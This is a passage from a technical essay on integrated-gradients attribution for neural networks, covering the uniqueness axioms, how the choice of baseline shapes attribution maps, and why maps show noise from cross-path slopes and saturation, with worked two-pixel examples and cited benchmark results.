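- While $x_2$ rises from 0 to 1, $x_1$ is 0 and the score doesn't change.
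- While $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1, $x_2$ is 1 and the score rises by 1, which goes to $x_1$.
- While $x_2$ falls back to 0, $x_1$ is 1 and the score falls by 1, which goes to $x_2$.

The attributions are $(1, -1)$, and they add up to 0 as completeness requires. The detour also satisfies linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, but no average over monotone paths could produce this result. So methods other than those Friedman described can also satisfy the four axioms.

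Detours can also violate sensitivity (a). Take $x_1(1 - x_2)$ with the same baseline, input and detour. The score rises from 0 to 1 and only $x_1$ differs between baseline and input, but the whole change happens while $x_2$ falls back to 0, so $x_2$ gets an attribution of 1 and $x_1$ gets 0. Lundstrom and colleagues therefore state that completeness implies sensitivity (a) only when the path is monotone. The 2017 paper mentions monotone paths in its prose but leaves the condition out of its formal definition. Lundstrom and colleagues found the same kind of gap in two other uniqueness proofs, both from 2020, and left open whether a method that is not a path method could also satisfy the four axioms.

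The claim about symmetry fails for a simpler reason. The axiom applies only when two features share their baseline value and their input value. Lerma and Lucas observe that a method may therefore use the straight path in those cases and a curved one everywhere else. They intend their example curve to be monotone, but it can double back when the features differ a lot. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give one that never does, for values between 0 and 1:

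$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i - x_i')\, t^{(x_i - x_i')^2}.$$

For baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, both exponents are 1 and the path is straight. For input $(1, 0.5)$, the exponents are 1 and 0.25, so $x_2$ rises faster than $x_1$ at the start. For the function $x_1 x_2$, this path attributes 0.4 to $x_1$ and 0.1 to $x_2$, whereas the straight path attributes 0.25 to each.

Lerma and Lucas admit that such curves are artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line for one without a justification. Still, the symmetry axiom alone does little to constrain the attribution map of a real scan, because a trained image network has hardly any pairs of pixels that can be swapped in every possible image without changing the score.

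### The repair

A stricter version of symmetry does not single out the straight path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn required attributions to swap whenever the values of two symmetric features swap, and found that a path with a corner still qualified. They used two other axioms to close the gaps.

Non-decreasing positivity, which Lundstrom and colleagues introduced in 2022, requires that no feature get a negative attribution if the function never falls as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value. This rules out the detour, which gave $x_2$ an attribution of −1 for a product that never falls as its factors rise. For smooth functions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is a monotone path method or an average of such methods.

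Affine scale invariance means that changing the units must not change the attributions. If a model takes a temperature in Fahrenheit and someone converts both the input and the model to Celsius, the temperature should get the same attribution. Changes of unit can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input that differs from it in every feature into all ones, so a path method must use a path of the same shape for every image. On the path from all zeros to all ones, every pair of features has matching baseline values and matching input values, so symmetry applies to every pair and forces the path onto the diagonal. Converting the diagonal back to the original units gives a straight line.

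Lundstrom and Razaviyayn establish integrated gradients as the only method that fits each of the following descriptions:

| Among which methods | Axioms | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Methods with a single monotone path | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | Smooth and ReLU |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | Smooth and ReLU |
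| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity | Smooth; ReLU if one adds non-decreasing positivity |
| All methods with a baseline | Credit by exponent in products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation | Smooth only |

The Shapley value preserves symmetry and does not depend on units, so the first row excludes it only because it averages over many paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the restriction to a single path because one path takes the least computation, which is only an argument from convenience.

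In the other rows, a principle rules out the Shapley value. Proportionality requires the attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Suppose a score equals $x_1 + x_2$ until it levels off at 1, and the input is $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients gives $(¼, ¾)$. The Shapley value gives $(½, ½)$, because either feature alone is enough to reach the maximum. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural for investors who put money into a common fund than for inputs to a network.

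Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the gradient of feature $i$ in one network is nowhere larger than the gradient of feature $j$ in another, then $i$ gets no more attribution per unit of change than $j$. Credit by exponent, the rule that gave $x_1$ a share of 100/101, applies to polynomials, and continuity under Taylor approximation extends it to other smooth functions.

These theorems are sound, but someone who rejects proportionality, symmetric monotonicity and credit by exponent can reasonably prefer Shapley values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method, since no cost-sharing method satisfies every desirable property either.

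### Paths that depend on the model

All these results concern paths that depend only on the baseline and the input. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) introduced adaptive paths, which also depend on the model's gradients. At each step, the method changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients.

Such a path is usually not straight, but it provably preserves symmetry. If two symmetric pixels have the same value, they also have the same gradient, so the rule moves both or neither. Pixels that start at the same value and have the same target therefore stay equal along the whole path and get the same attribution.

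This does not contradict the uniqueness theorem. To prove that a curved path breaks symmetry, one fixes the path and then constructs a function on which it treats two symmetric pixels unequally. The proof doesn't apply to an adaptive path, which would take a different route through the constructed function. The straight path preserves symmetry for every function, while an adaptive method finds a suitable path for the one function being explained. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that in practice people always explain one given network.

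However, adaptive paths can violate linearity. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave this question for further study, but a small example shows that their rule violates it. Take baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. For the function $x_1 x_2$, both features move together and the attributions are $(0.5, 0.5)$. For the function $x_1$, they are $(1, 0)$ on any path. Linearity would therefore require $(1.5, 0.5)$ for the sum $x_1 x_2 + x_1$. But in the sum, $x_2$ has the smaller gradient at the start, so it moves first, while the score stays at 0. Then $x_1$ moves and gets the whole change, so the attributions are $(2, 0)$. The rule also depends on units, because changing a feature's units rescales its gradient and may change the order in which the features move.

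### What the axioms do not guarantee

The axiomatic approach rules out only those artefacts of the attribution method that violate an axiom, although Sundararajan and colleagues stated their 2017 conclusion without this limit. Kapishnikov and colleagues show an integrated-gradients map for a photograph of a house finch in which attribution falls on the bird but also scatters widely over the rest of the picture, even though the map satisfies every axiom in the 2017 paper.

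The axioms can even require attributions that look like noise. Suppose a class score includes a small term $c(x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two background pixels. If both have a brightness of 1, the term adds nothing to the score. But with a black baseline, linearity, completeness and sensitivity (b) together require the term to add $c$ to the attribution of $x_1$ and $-c$ to that of $x_2$. Sensitivity (b) would guarantee zero attribution for these pixels only if the score did not depend on them for any image.

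The axioms do not guarantee sparse maps either. If a score depends on the sum of 100 equally bright pixels, symmetry requires their attributions to be equal, so a map that marks only one of them violates the axiom.

An attribution map can also change abruptly when the image changes only slightly. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives about $(1, 0)$ at the input $(1, 1.01)$ and about $(0, 1)$ at $(1.01, 1)$. At $(1, 1)$ the attribution is undefined, because the straight path runs along the kink, where the function has no gradient. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that ReLU and max functions can make attributions unstable in this way, and that attributions change gradually if the network's gradient does.

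The axioms refer only to the function, the input and the baseline, so they don't require an attribution to make medical sense. If a network relies on a pen mark, a map that highlights the mark can satisfy all of them.

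## The baseline as a stand-in for absence

Even when the shape of the path is fixed, an integrated-gradients map depends on the baseline, the input where the path starts. The baseline should represent missingness, the absence of the features that matter. But most image networks have no input that means "nothing here", and they process any baseline like any other image.

### The two conditions of 2017

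In the 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues say that a good baseline should have a class score close to zero and carry no signal of its own.

The first condition makes a map easier to read. By completeness, if $F(x')$ is almost zero, the attributions sum to roughly the input's score, and the reader can ignore the baseline's score. If the baseline scored 0.4 and the input 0.9, the attributions would sum to only 0.5. Checking the condition takes one run of the network, and people still use it to justify their choice of baseline. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark that tests attribution methods on 14 networks for molecular graphs, uses all-zero baselines because none of its networks detects a pattern in them.

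However, a low score doesn't make an image empty. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an adversarial image, which someone has altered slightly to mislead a network. A photograph of a microscope altered in this way may score zero for "elephant". It would then meet the first condition as the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, but the map could contain artefacts of the microscope picture and of the alteration. An unaltered photograph of a microscope would probably also score close to zero for "elephant", so the first condition excludes very little.

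The second condition, a complete absence of signal, is meant to ensure that the map reflects only the input. Unlike the first condition, it comes with no test. Sundararajan and colleagues think that a black image and an image of noise both meet it, and they prefer black because it may show edges more cleanly. For text networks they use a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents the least important input possible.

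### Two baselines that both score zero

The earlier product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ equals 3 at the input $(1, 3)$ and 0 at the baselines $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$.

From $(0, 0)$, the straight path runs through the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient for $x_1$ equals $x_2$, which averages 1.5 along the path. Since $x_1$ moves by 1, its attribution is 1.5. The gradient for $x_2$ averages 0.5 and $x_2$ moves by 3, so its attribution is also 1.5.

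From the baseline $(1, 0)$, the path runs through $(1, 3\alpha)$. Now $x_1$ doesn't change, so its attribution is 0. The gradient for $x_2$ is 1 along the whole path, so its attribution is 3.

In fact every baseline of the form $(a, 0)$ scores 0, and the attributions are

$$\big(1.5\,(1 - a),\; 1.5\,(1 + a)\big).$$

With $a = 2$ the attributions are $(-1.5, 4.5)$, so $x_1$ now appears to count against the result. The total is 3 in every case, so the first condition does not constrain how it is split between the two features.

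The second condition favours $(0, 0)$ only if zero means absence for both features. Suppose $x_2$ measures the size of a lesion and $x_1$ is a scanner setting that equals 1 on every scan. A scan without a lesion is then $(1, 0)$, and $(0, 0)$ describes a scan that no machine would produce. The formula is the same whether or not zero means absence, so somebody who knows what the features mean has to decide which baseline represents absence.

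### Blindness to the baseline's own colour

Because of the factor $x_i - x_i'$, a pixel that has its baseline value gets zero attribution, however much the network's output depends on it. Pixels close to the baseline colour also tend to get small attributions, since the size of an attribution can't exceed $|x_i - x_i'|$ times the steepest gradient on the path.

The score $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2(1 - x_1)$ is high when a dark pixel $x_1$ lies next to a bright pixel $x_2$. At the input $(0, 1)$ the score is 1. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the bright pixel, because the dark pixel has the same value in the baseline and the input. But brightening the dark pixel would lower the score to 0, so the network depends on it too. With a white baseline, which also scores 0, the dark pixel gets all the credit.

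Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined this problem in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, an interactive article in the journal *Distill*. With a black baseline, the attribution map for a photograph of a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. Readers could choose any colour in a photograph as the baseline, and pixels of that colour then dropped out of the map, even if they were part of the main object.

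Their other example is a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar and the baseline were both 0, blood sugar would get no attribution, although a value of 0 would be fatal. They point out that a baseline is meant to work this way, since a map shouldn't highlight missing features. It causes problems when the value chosen for "missing" is also one that real inputs can take.

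A pixel far from the baseline colour can also get an attribution of zero. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) constructed scores for images with only two pixels, each with a value between 0 and 255. The score is 1 when both pixels are mid-grey, at $(127, 127)$. At the other points of a 20 by 20 grid it takes random values of up to 0.5, and it is smoothly interpolated between points. At the peak, a small change to either pixel makes the score drop sharply, so both are equally important there. Yet for some of these scores, integrated gradients gave one pixel an attribution of zero.

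This can happen because the average covers the whole path, so if the score falls as $x_1$ rises early on the path, that fall can cancel the steep rise near the end. Kapishnikov and colleagues consider this a defect, since training from a different random initialization could change how the network behaves on images far from the input. One could reply that the method explains the whole change from the baseline, including the early part, and that trained networks are probably smoother than random grids. Even so, a zero in the map is weak evidence that a pixel doesn't matter.

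### What the common baselines ask

Each of the usual baselines amounts to a different comparison.

| Baseline | Question | What it hides | Distance from images the model has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | What do the lighter parts add to darkness? | Black and very dark pixels | Far: a valid picture, but an outlier |
| White | What do the darker parts add to a blank page? | White and very bright pixels | Far, for the same reason |
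| Blurred copy | What does fine detail add to the rough layout? | Smooth areas | Fairly close: similar to a photograph out of focus |
| Uniform noise | What does the picture add to random pixels? | Pixels that happen to match the noise | Very far |
| Mean image | What distinguishes this image from the average? | Pixels of average colour | Typical values, but hardly any real image looks like it |
| Training sample | Why does this image score higher than that one? | Whatever both have in the same place | None at the start, but the blends on the path are unfamiliar |

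The last column matters because the method collects gradients all along the path. The early part of a path from black lies outside the training data, and Sarpong and Commey note that training does not constrain the gradients there. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, consider uniform noise no better than black in this respect. They suspect that no fixed baseline both suits all inputs and stays close to the data.

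Many image networks expect inputs with the training data's average colour already subtracted. For these networks, an array of zeros represents that average colour rather than black, so "zero baseline" in a paper may mean either.

Kapishnikov and colleagues ran integrated gradients from a black baseline and from a white one, then combined the maps. In their example of a black beetle, the black baseline alone put the attribution on the bright background, and adding the white baseline brought out the beetle as well. They argue that this gives every pixel an equal chance of receiving attribution, because on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel's distances from black and from white always add up to 1.

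This holds for distances, but the differences in the formula are signed. If the score is linear and pixel $i$ has the coefficient $w_i$, the black baseline gives $w_i x_i$ and the white one gives $w_i(x_i - 1)$. Their average is $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$, the same as for a mid-grey baseline, so averaging only moves the blind spot to mid-grey. In a real network, the gradients on the two paths differ, so the two attributions will not cancel completely.

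A blurred baseline replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change, so the attribution map favours edges and texture. If the blur is light, the network may still recognise the object, and the baseline then fails to represent its absence.

Sturmfels and colleagues also tried the opposite of a blurred copy, a maximum-distance baseline that sets each pixel to whichever end of the scale is further from its value. Every pixel then differs from its baseline value by at least half the range, so none is denied attribution for matching the baseline. But this baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, which makes it a poor stand-in for absence.

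If the baseline is uniform noise between 0 and 1, roughly one value in ten falls within 0.05 of the corresponding image value and so gets almost no weight. In a colour photograph with 150,528 values, that is about 15,000 values, in different places on every run.

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses a more constrained kind of noise as a baseline for recordings of brain activity. The noise has the same mean and variance as the training data, so it destroys only the patterns over time. The study also used a zero baseline, which represents the complete absence of a signal, to see how stable the results were.

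The baseline can be the mean of the data. Sarpong and Commey point out that for ImageNet this is a uniform grey image. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) illustrates the blind spot of a mean baseline with the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions circle around two lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, all three variables seemed to have little importance near the centre of the system. The paper also warns that a mean state may never occur in reality, which is common when there are many variables.

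Using a real training image as the baseline avoids starting from an input unlike the training data, but the image has content of its own. If it belongs to the same class as the input, there may be almost no difference in score to explain. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers for microscope slides of tissue, therefore takes its baselines for tumour slides from slides without tumours. It does not use the dataset mean because that mean often favours the more common class.

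### Tests on photographs

Sturmfels and colleagues compared most of these baselines on 1,000 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They ranked the pixels by attribution, replaced the top-ranked ones with the mean or blurred values, and recorded how fast the logit fell. Uniform noise and training images did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the replacement pixels were also blurred.

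In another test, they removed a box around the centre of mass of each map. All baselines performed about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps. Objects tend to be in the middle of a photograph, so even a random map often has its centre in the right place.

The result for the blurred baseline shows that a removal test may favour the baseline that defines absence in the same way as the test. The same problem affects the test by Goh and colleagues, who replaced the top-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with uniform noise. On DenseNet121, the area under the curve of the falling score (lower is better) was 23.63 for a zero baseline and 21.51 for a single noise baseline. Averaging over 20 noise baselines barely lowered it further, to 21.43, but made the maps smoother, with a noise measure of 1.39, compared with 1.62 for a single noise baseline and 1.52 for zero.

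Kapishnikov and colleagues started from a blurred photograph, restored the top-ranked pixels first, and measured how much of the original class probability came back. They did not include a blurred baseline, so none of the methods had the advantage of a baseline that matched the starting image. They also checked how well the maps matched the objects' outlines. Higher is better in all columns.

| Baseline | Restored probability, ResNet50 | Restored probability, Inception | Agreement with outlines |
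|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.710 |
| Black and white | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.729 |
| Four random images | 0.623 | 0.595 | 0.709 |

On ResNet50, a black baseline did no better than the plain gradient, which reached 0.521. Random baselines did best there but had no advantage on the outlines. They also take twice as much computation as the black-and-white pair and give a different map on every run. Together, the three studies suggest that black is a poor default for photographs, but they don't establish which baseline is best, and Sturmfels and colleagues explicitly refrained from naming one.

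### Averaging over training images

A single training image is an arbitrary comparison, but one can average over many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this expected gradients. If $D$ is the distribution of training images, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \right].$$

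To estimate it, one draws a random training image $x'$ and a random position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, takes the gradient at that point on the path from $x'$ to the input $x$, and multiplies it by $x - x'$. The attribution is the average over many such draws. A modified form of completeness still holds, in which the attributions add up to $F(x)$ minus the average score of the training images.

For a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, that average is about 0.001 on the probability scale, which automatically satisfies the first condition of 2017. For a scan classifier with disease in half of its training images, it would be about 0.5. The attributions for a scan with a score of 0.95 would then sum to only 0.45, and those for a healthy scan would have a negative sum.

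Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrated expected gradients on handwritten digits. They set the brightness of the top left corner of each image to encode the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. The network relied heavily on this patch, and expected gradients highlighted it. An edge detector produced a more plausible picture, but one that did not depend on the network. With a black baseline, the attribution would have missed the patch in images of 0, where it is black.

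Averaging reduces the blindness but doesn't remove it. For a linear score, expected gradients gives $w_i$ times the pixel's difference from its average over the training images, so a pixel exactly at its average still gets zero attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues also concede that the user must now choose a distribution instead of an image, and ask whether this only postpones the problem.

The method needs more gradient evaluations than integrated gradients, because each draw varies both the baseline and the position on the path. On an artificial dataset, Erion and colleagues found that the attributions settled after 100 to 200 draws, and they used 200 in their benchmarks. Images have far more features and may need more draws. Computing a separate 50-step integral for each of 200 baselines would take 10,000 gradient evaluations.

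Using attributions during training, for example to penalise a network for relying on the wrong features, takes even more computation. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reported 1.12 seconds per training step for a ResNet-50 network with 32 reference images, compared with 0.0086 seconds for its own method. Memory use was 14.57 GB, compared with 4.21 GB.

### Weighting the baselines

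Expected gradients gives all baselines equal weight. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, instead set the weights separately for each image. They compute a map from each baseline and count how many top-ranked pixels they have to mask before the score falls to a set fraction of its original value. Each baseline's weight is inversely proportional to its count. If they have to mask 1,000 pixels using the map from a black baseline and 3,000 using the map from a white one, black gets a weight of ¾ and white ¼.

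A binary search finds the count in about 16 runs of the network per baseline for a 224 by 224 image. The baselines include a black image, a white image, the median colour of the photograph, the average colour of its corners, and two images of random noise.

Tran and colleagues compared this with equal weights on seven ImageNet networks. In a deletion test, the area under the falling score curve shrank by 19% to 36%, for example from 0.057 to 0.037 on ResNet101. Overlap with the object rose by 6% to 19%.

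The deletion result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the weights are higher for baselines whose maps make the score fall quickly when pixels are masked, and the deletion test measures nearly the same thing. The gain in overlap is more independent evidence, provided that the networks use the object. Masking also requires a neutral value for the masked pixels, and choosing that value poses the same problem as choosing a baseline, which the procedure was meant to solve.

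### Starting from points along the path

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of averaging over baselines that takes less computation. It keeps one initial baseline, such as black, and draws the baselines to average over from the straight path between it and the input. When the initial baseline is black, these are dimmed versions of the input.

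Starting at the point $s$ of the path simply leaves out everything before $s$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; b_s) = (x_i - x_i') \int_s^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha, \qquad b_s = x' + s(x - x').$$

The gradient at position $\alpha$ therefore counts only for starting points before $\alpha$. If the starting points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share $\alpha$ of them lies before it, and the average is

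$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \alpha\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

This is ordinary integrated gradients with a weight that grows from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. It is one case of path-weighted integrated gradients, which allows other weights along the path. It needs no random sampling, so it takes no more computation than the original. With $m$ gradients, the error for smooth functions shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, compared with $1/\sqrt{m}$ for random sampling.

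The main benefit claimed for the weighting is less noise. Kamalov and colleagues model the gradient as a signal plus random fluctuations that are independent from one point of the path to the next. Under this assumption, the weighting cuts the variance of an attribution to $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = 1/3$ of its unweighted value. They confirmed this by adding artificial noise to the gradients of three functions with three variables each, and found ratios from 0.334 to 0.339. They did not test the method on an image network.

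The weighting also shrinks the signal. For a linear score the gradient is constant, so every attribution falls to half its value. The standard deviation of the noise falls only to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%, so the map becomes noisier relative to its signal. The signal-to-noise ratio is better if the important gradients come late on the path.

In image networks, large gradients tend to come early in the path. In the brightness experiment of 2016, most scores had levelled off by a fifth of full brightness. When gradients are weighted by their position along the path, the attributions sum to the score at the input minus the average score along the path. For a score that rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the first fifth and then stays flat, that sum is only 0.1. The weighting therefore discards most of the evidence and gives the largest weights to the saturated stretch. It also doesn't fix the black baseline's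 blindness to black pixels, which stay black in every dimmed copy.

### One right baseline or many questions

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that most deep networks have a natural baseline. This is most convincing when a model has learned during training to treat a particular input as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that learned to fill in words hidden behind a special mask symbol. For this model, the symbol means that the position holds no information, which makes it an obvious baseline. Models that only predict the next word have no such symbol, and they never learned to treat the usual substitutes, such as zeros, as missing information.

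Even the mask symbol is an imperfect baseline. Training hides whole words, so the model was trained on the mask and the word but probably not on the blends between them, where integrated gradients computes its gradients. Most image classifiers have no learned symbol for absence, though blanking out random patches during training might create one.

On the other view, the right baseline depends on the question. For the product $x_1 x_2$, Sarpong and Commey regard the attributions from $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ as correct answers to different questions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* likewise says an explicit baseline can be an advantage, because it makes clear which question is being asked. For a weather model, the baseline could be the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast, or another run of the same forecast, depending on what the user wants to explain.

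To avoid choosing a baseline image, *FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference as a prediction, given as probabilities over the classes. But the product example shows that many inputs can share a prediction and still lead to different attributions, so a method of this kind needs another rule to determine the path.

For image networks, the evidence better supports the view that each baseline defines a different comparison, but not all of these comparisons are equally useful. The doctored microscope, for example, defines one that nobody needs. When there is no particular alternative to compare a photograph with, averaging over training images as baselines, or comparing the maps from black and white baselines, is safer than relying on black alone. A radiologist usually wants to compare an image with one of the same patient without the disease, which a healthy counterfactual image is meant to approximate.

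## Why unrelated regions receive attribution

Even with a sensible baseline, an integrated-gradients map usually puts some attribution on regions that seem unrelated to the predicted class. Sometimes the model uses those regions as context. The rest is attribution noise, which comes from the method or from the shape of the model's function. Researchers have proposed at least five causes: a score that changes steeply in directions off the path, saturation, path images unlike the training data, numerical error, and the factor $x_i - x_i'$, which carries the brightness of the image into the map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls it uncertain whether the noise in such maps reflects features the model has learned or only the limits of the method.

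### Slopes across the path

Two pixels are enough to produce large attributions that have little to do with how the score rises. Take

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\,x_1\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. On the straight path both pixels have the value $\alpha$, so the bracket is zero and the score is simply $\alpha$. It rises evenly from 0 to 1. The gradients on the path are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1} = 1 + 20x_1 - 10x_2 = 1 + 10\alpha, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2} = -10x_1 = -10\alpha.$$

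The two pixels' gradients average 6 and −5 along the path. Each pixel's value changes by 1, so the attributions are also 6 and −5, which add up to 1 as completeness requires.

To see where these numbers come from, we can split each gradient into a part that points along the path and a part at right angles to it. The part along the path is ½ for each pixel, because both rise together and the score rises at rate 1. This leaves $½ + 10\alpha$ for $x_1$ and the same amount with a minus sign for $x_2$, which average 5.5 and −5.5. Hence

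$$(6, -5) = (0.5,\, 0.5) + (5.5,\, -5.5).$$

The first pair accounts for the entire rise in the score. The second pair comes from the slopes across the path and adds up to zero.

These slopes are steep. At the midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$ the score is 0.5. Brightening $x_2$ by 0.1 lowers it to 0, and darkening $x_2$ by 0.1 raises it to 1. The straight path moves all pixels together and never reaches either of these points, but the attributions still reflect these changes because a pixel's gradient measures how the score would change if that pixel moved alone.

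### Whether the −5 is noise

The −5 is correct as a description of $F$. The score depends heavily on $x_2$, since resetting $x_2$ to 0 at the input would raise the score from 1 to 11. Raising $x_1$ first gives attributions of $(11, -10)$, and raising $x_2$ first gives $(1, 0)$. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so it is also $(6, -5)$.

The axioms also require this result, much as they required opposite attributions for the background pixels in $c(x_1 - x_2)$. Expanded, $F$ is $x_1 + 10x_1^2 - 10x_1x_2$. The first two terms give $x_1$ an attribution of 11, and symmetry splits the −10 from the product evenly between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

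However, the −5 is misleading as an explanation of why this image scores 1 and a black one scores 0. The term $10x_1(x_1 - x_2)$ responds to contrast between the two pixels, which are equal at every point on the path from the baseline to the input. If the pixels are in a smooth background and always have nearly the same value, the −5 describes behaviour that no real image triggers. If some photographs have an edge there, the term may be a useful edge detector, but it still didn't produce this score. I would count the −5 as noise for this prediction, even though it reflects a real property of $F$.

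*IDGI* splits each step of the path into a part along the gradient, which produces the whole change in score, and a sideways part, which leaves the score unchanged. It defines the sideways part as noise and gives credit only for the part along the gradient. For $F$, this gives attributions of about 0.63 for $x_1$ and 0.37 for $x_2$. The large attributions of opposite sign are gone, but $x_2$ now has a positive attribution even though brightening it doesn't raise the score at any point on the path.

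### The 2021 diagnosis

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that real networks have the same problem. They compared the length of the full gradient, over all pixels, with the slope of the score along the path, and found that the gradient was about an order of magnitude larger. In their example photograph, the slope along the path was close to zero from $\alpha = 0.3$ onwards, but the gradient remained large. Similarly, the gradient of the two-pixel function at the midpoint has length 7.8, 11 times the slope along the path over the same distance.

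A large ratio is not surprising in itself. A ratio of ten means the gradient is about 84 degrees from the path. Two random directions in a space with 150,528 dimensions are typically within a fraction of a degree of perpendicular, so the gradient is much better aligned with the path than a random direction would be. A linear score with many positive and negative coefficients can also have a large gradient and a small slope along the path, even though its attributions are exactly right.

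The second part of the diagnosis, that gradients at different steps point in similar directions, is therefore more important. If the sideways slopes pointed in different directions, they would mostly cancel and do little harm. The average of 200 independent gradients of equal length would be about a fourteenth as long as one of them. For the photograph of the house finch, Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the gradients at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.5 and 0.9 with those at all other steps and found that they tended to point in similar directions. In the two-pixel example, the gradients at these three points are $(2, -1)$, $(6, -5)$ and $(10, -9)$. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, is at least 0.96 for every pair, so they add up instead of cancelling.

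This doesn't fit well with gradient shattering, another common explanation, which Sarpong and Commey discuss alongside saturation. Shattered gradients vary from one input to the next almost like white noise. They would make a map based on a single gradient noisy, but averaging gradients along the path should remove much of that noise.

The evidence for the 2021 diagnosis is thin, since Kapishnikov and colleagues illustrate each of their two measurements with one photograph. Gradients would also point in similar directions if the network relied on the same real evidence at every brightness. They claim only to have found one source of noise, and they mention curvature, numerical error and baseline choice as explanations others have proposed.

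They also ran a larger test with closed paths. Each path went in straight lines from a photograph to a random point, then to a second random point and back to the photograph. They argue that each pixel's attributions should sum to zero over all possible closed paths, because each path cancels with its reverse. On 10,000 such paths from 200 ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients had a mean squared error between $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ for MobileNet and $6.7 \times 10^{-7}$ for ResNet. The square root of the smaller figure is about 0.0006 per pixel value, roughly 90 times what each of 150,528 values would get if a score of 1 were split evenly among them.

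A closed path leaves such a remainder whenever pixels interact. For the two-pixel function, going from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, then to $(1, 0)$ and back to $(0, 0)$ leaves −5 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$. The test therefore confirms that attributions along straight segments include large interactions, but it doesn't show which pixels in an ordinary map are wrong. Its random points also take the path far from any photograph.

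### How much comes from saturation

The evidence on saturation is broader. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the path where the logit of the labelled class first exceeded 90% of its total rise, and computed a separate map for each part. By completeness, the attributions in the early map sum to 90% of the rise and those in the late map to 10%. They used 2,500 ImageNet photographs, three networks, 200 steps and a zero baseline, which is grey for these networks.

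| Average over 2,500 photographs | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the split on the path | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Late attribution divided by early attribution (absolute values) | 2.54 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Cosine similarity, early and late maps | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity, early and full maps | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, late and full maps | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

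The late part of the path accounts for a tenth of the rise in the logit but contributes about two thirds or more of the attribution, measured in absolute values. The full map also resembles the late map more than the early one. Even the part after the logit reaches 99% of its rise contributes 1.6 times as much as the rest of the path on Inception-v3, about the same amount on ResNet-50 and 0.8 times as much on VGG-19.

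Dividing these averages by the length of each part gives rough rates. On Inception-v3, attribution builds up about equally fast before and after the split, while the logit rises more than 20 times as fast before it. One would expect this if most of the attribution came from slopes across the path, which can stay steep after the score levels off.

However, the late part does contain some signal. Miglani and colleagues removed pixels from highest-ranked to lowest, then repeated the test in reverse order, and measured the area between the two score curves. A ranking unrelated to importance would give an area of about 0. On Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for the early map, 0.157 for the late map and 0.249 for the full map. On all three networks, the late map's area was slightly more than half the early map's.

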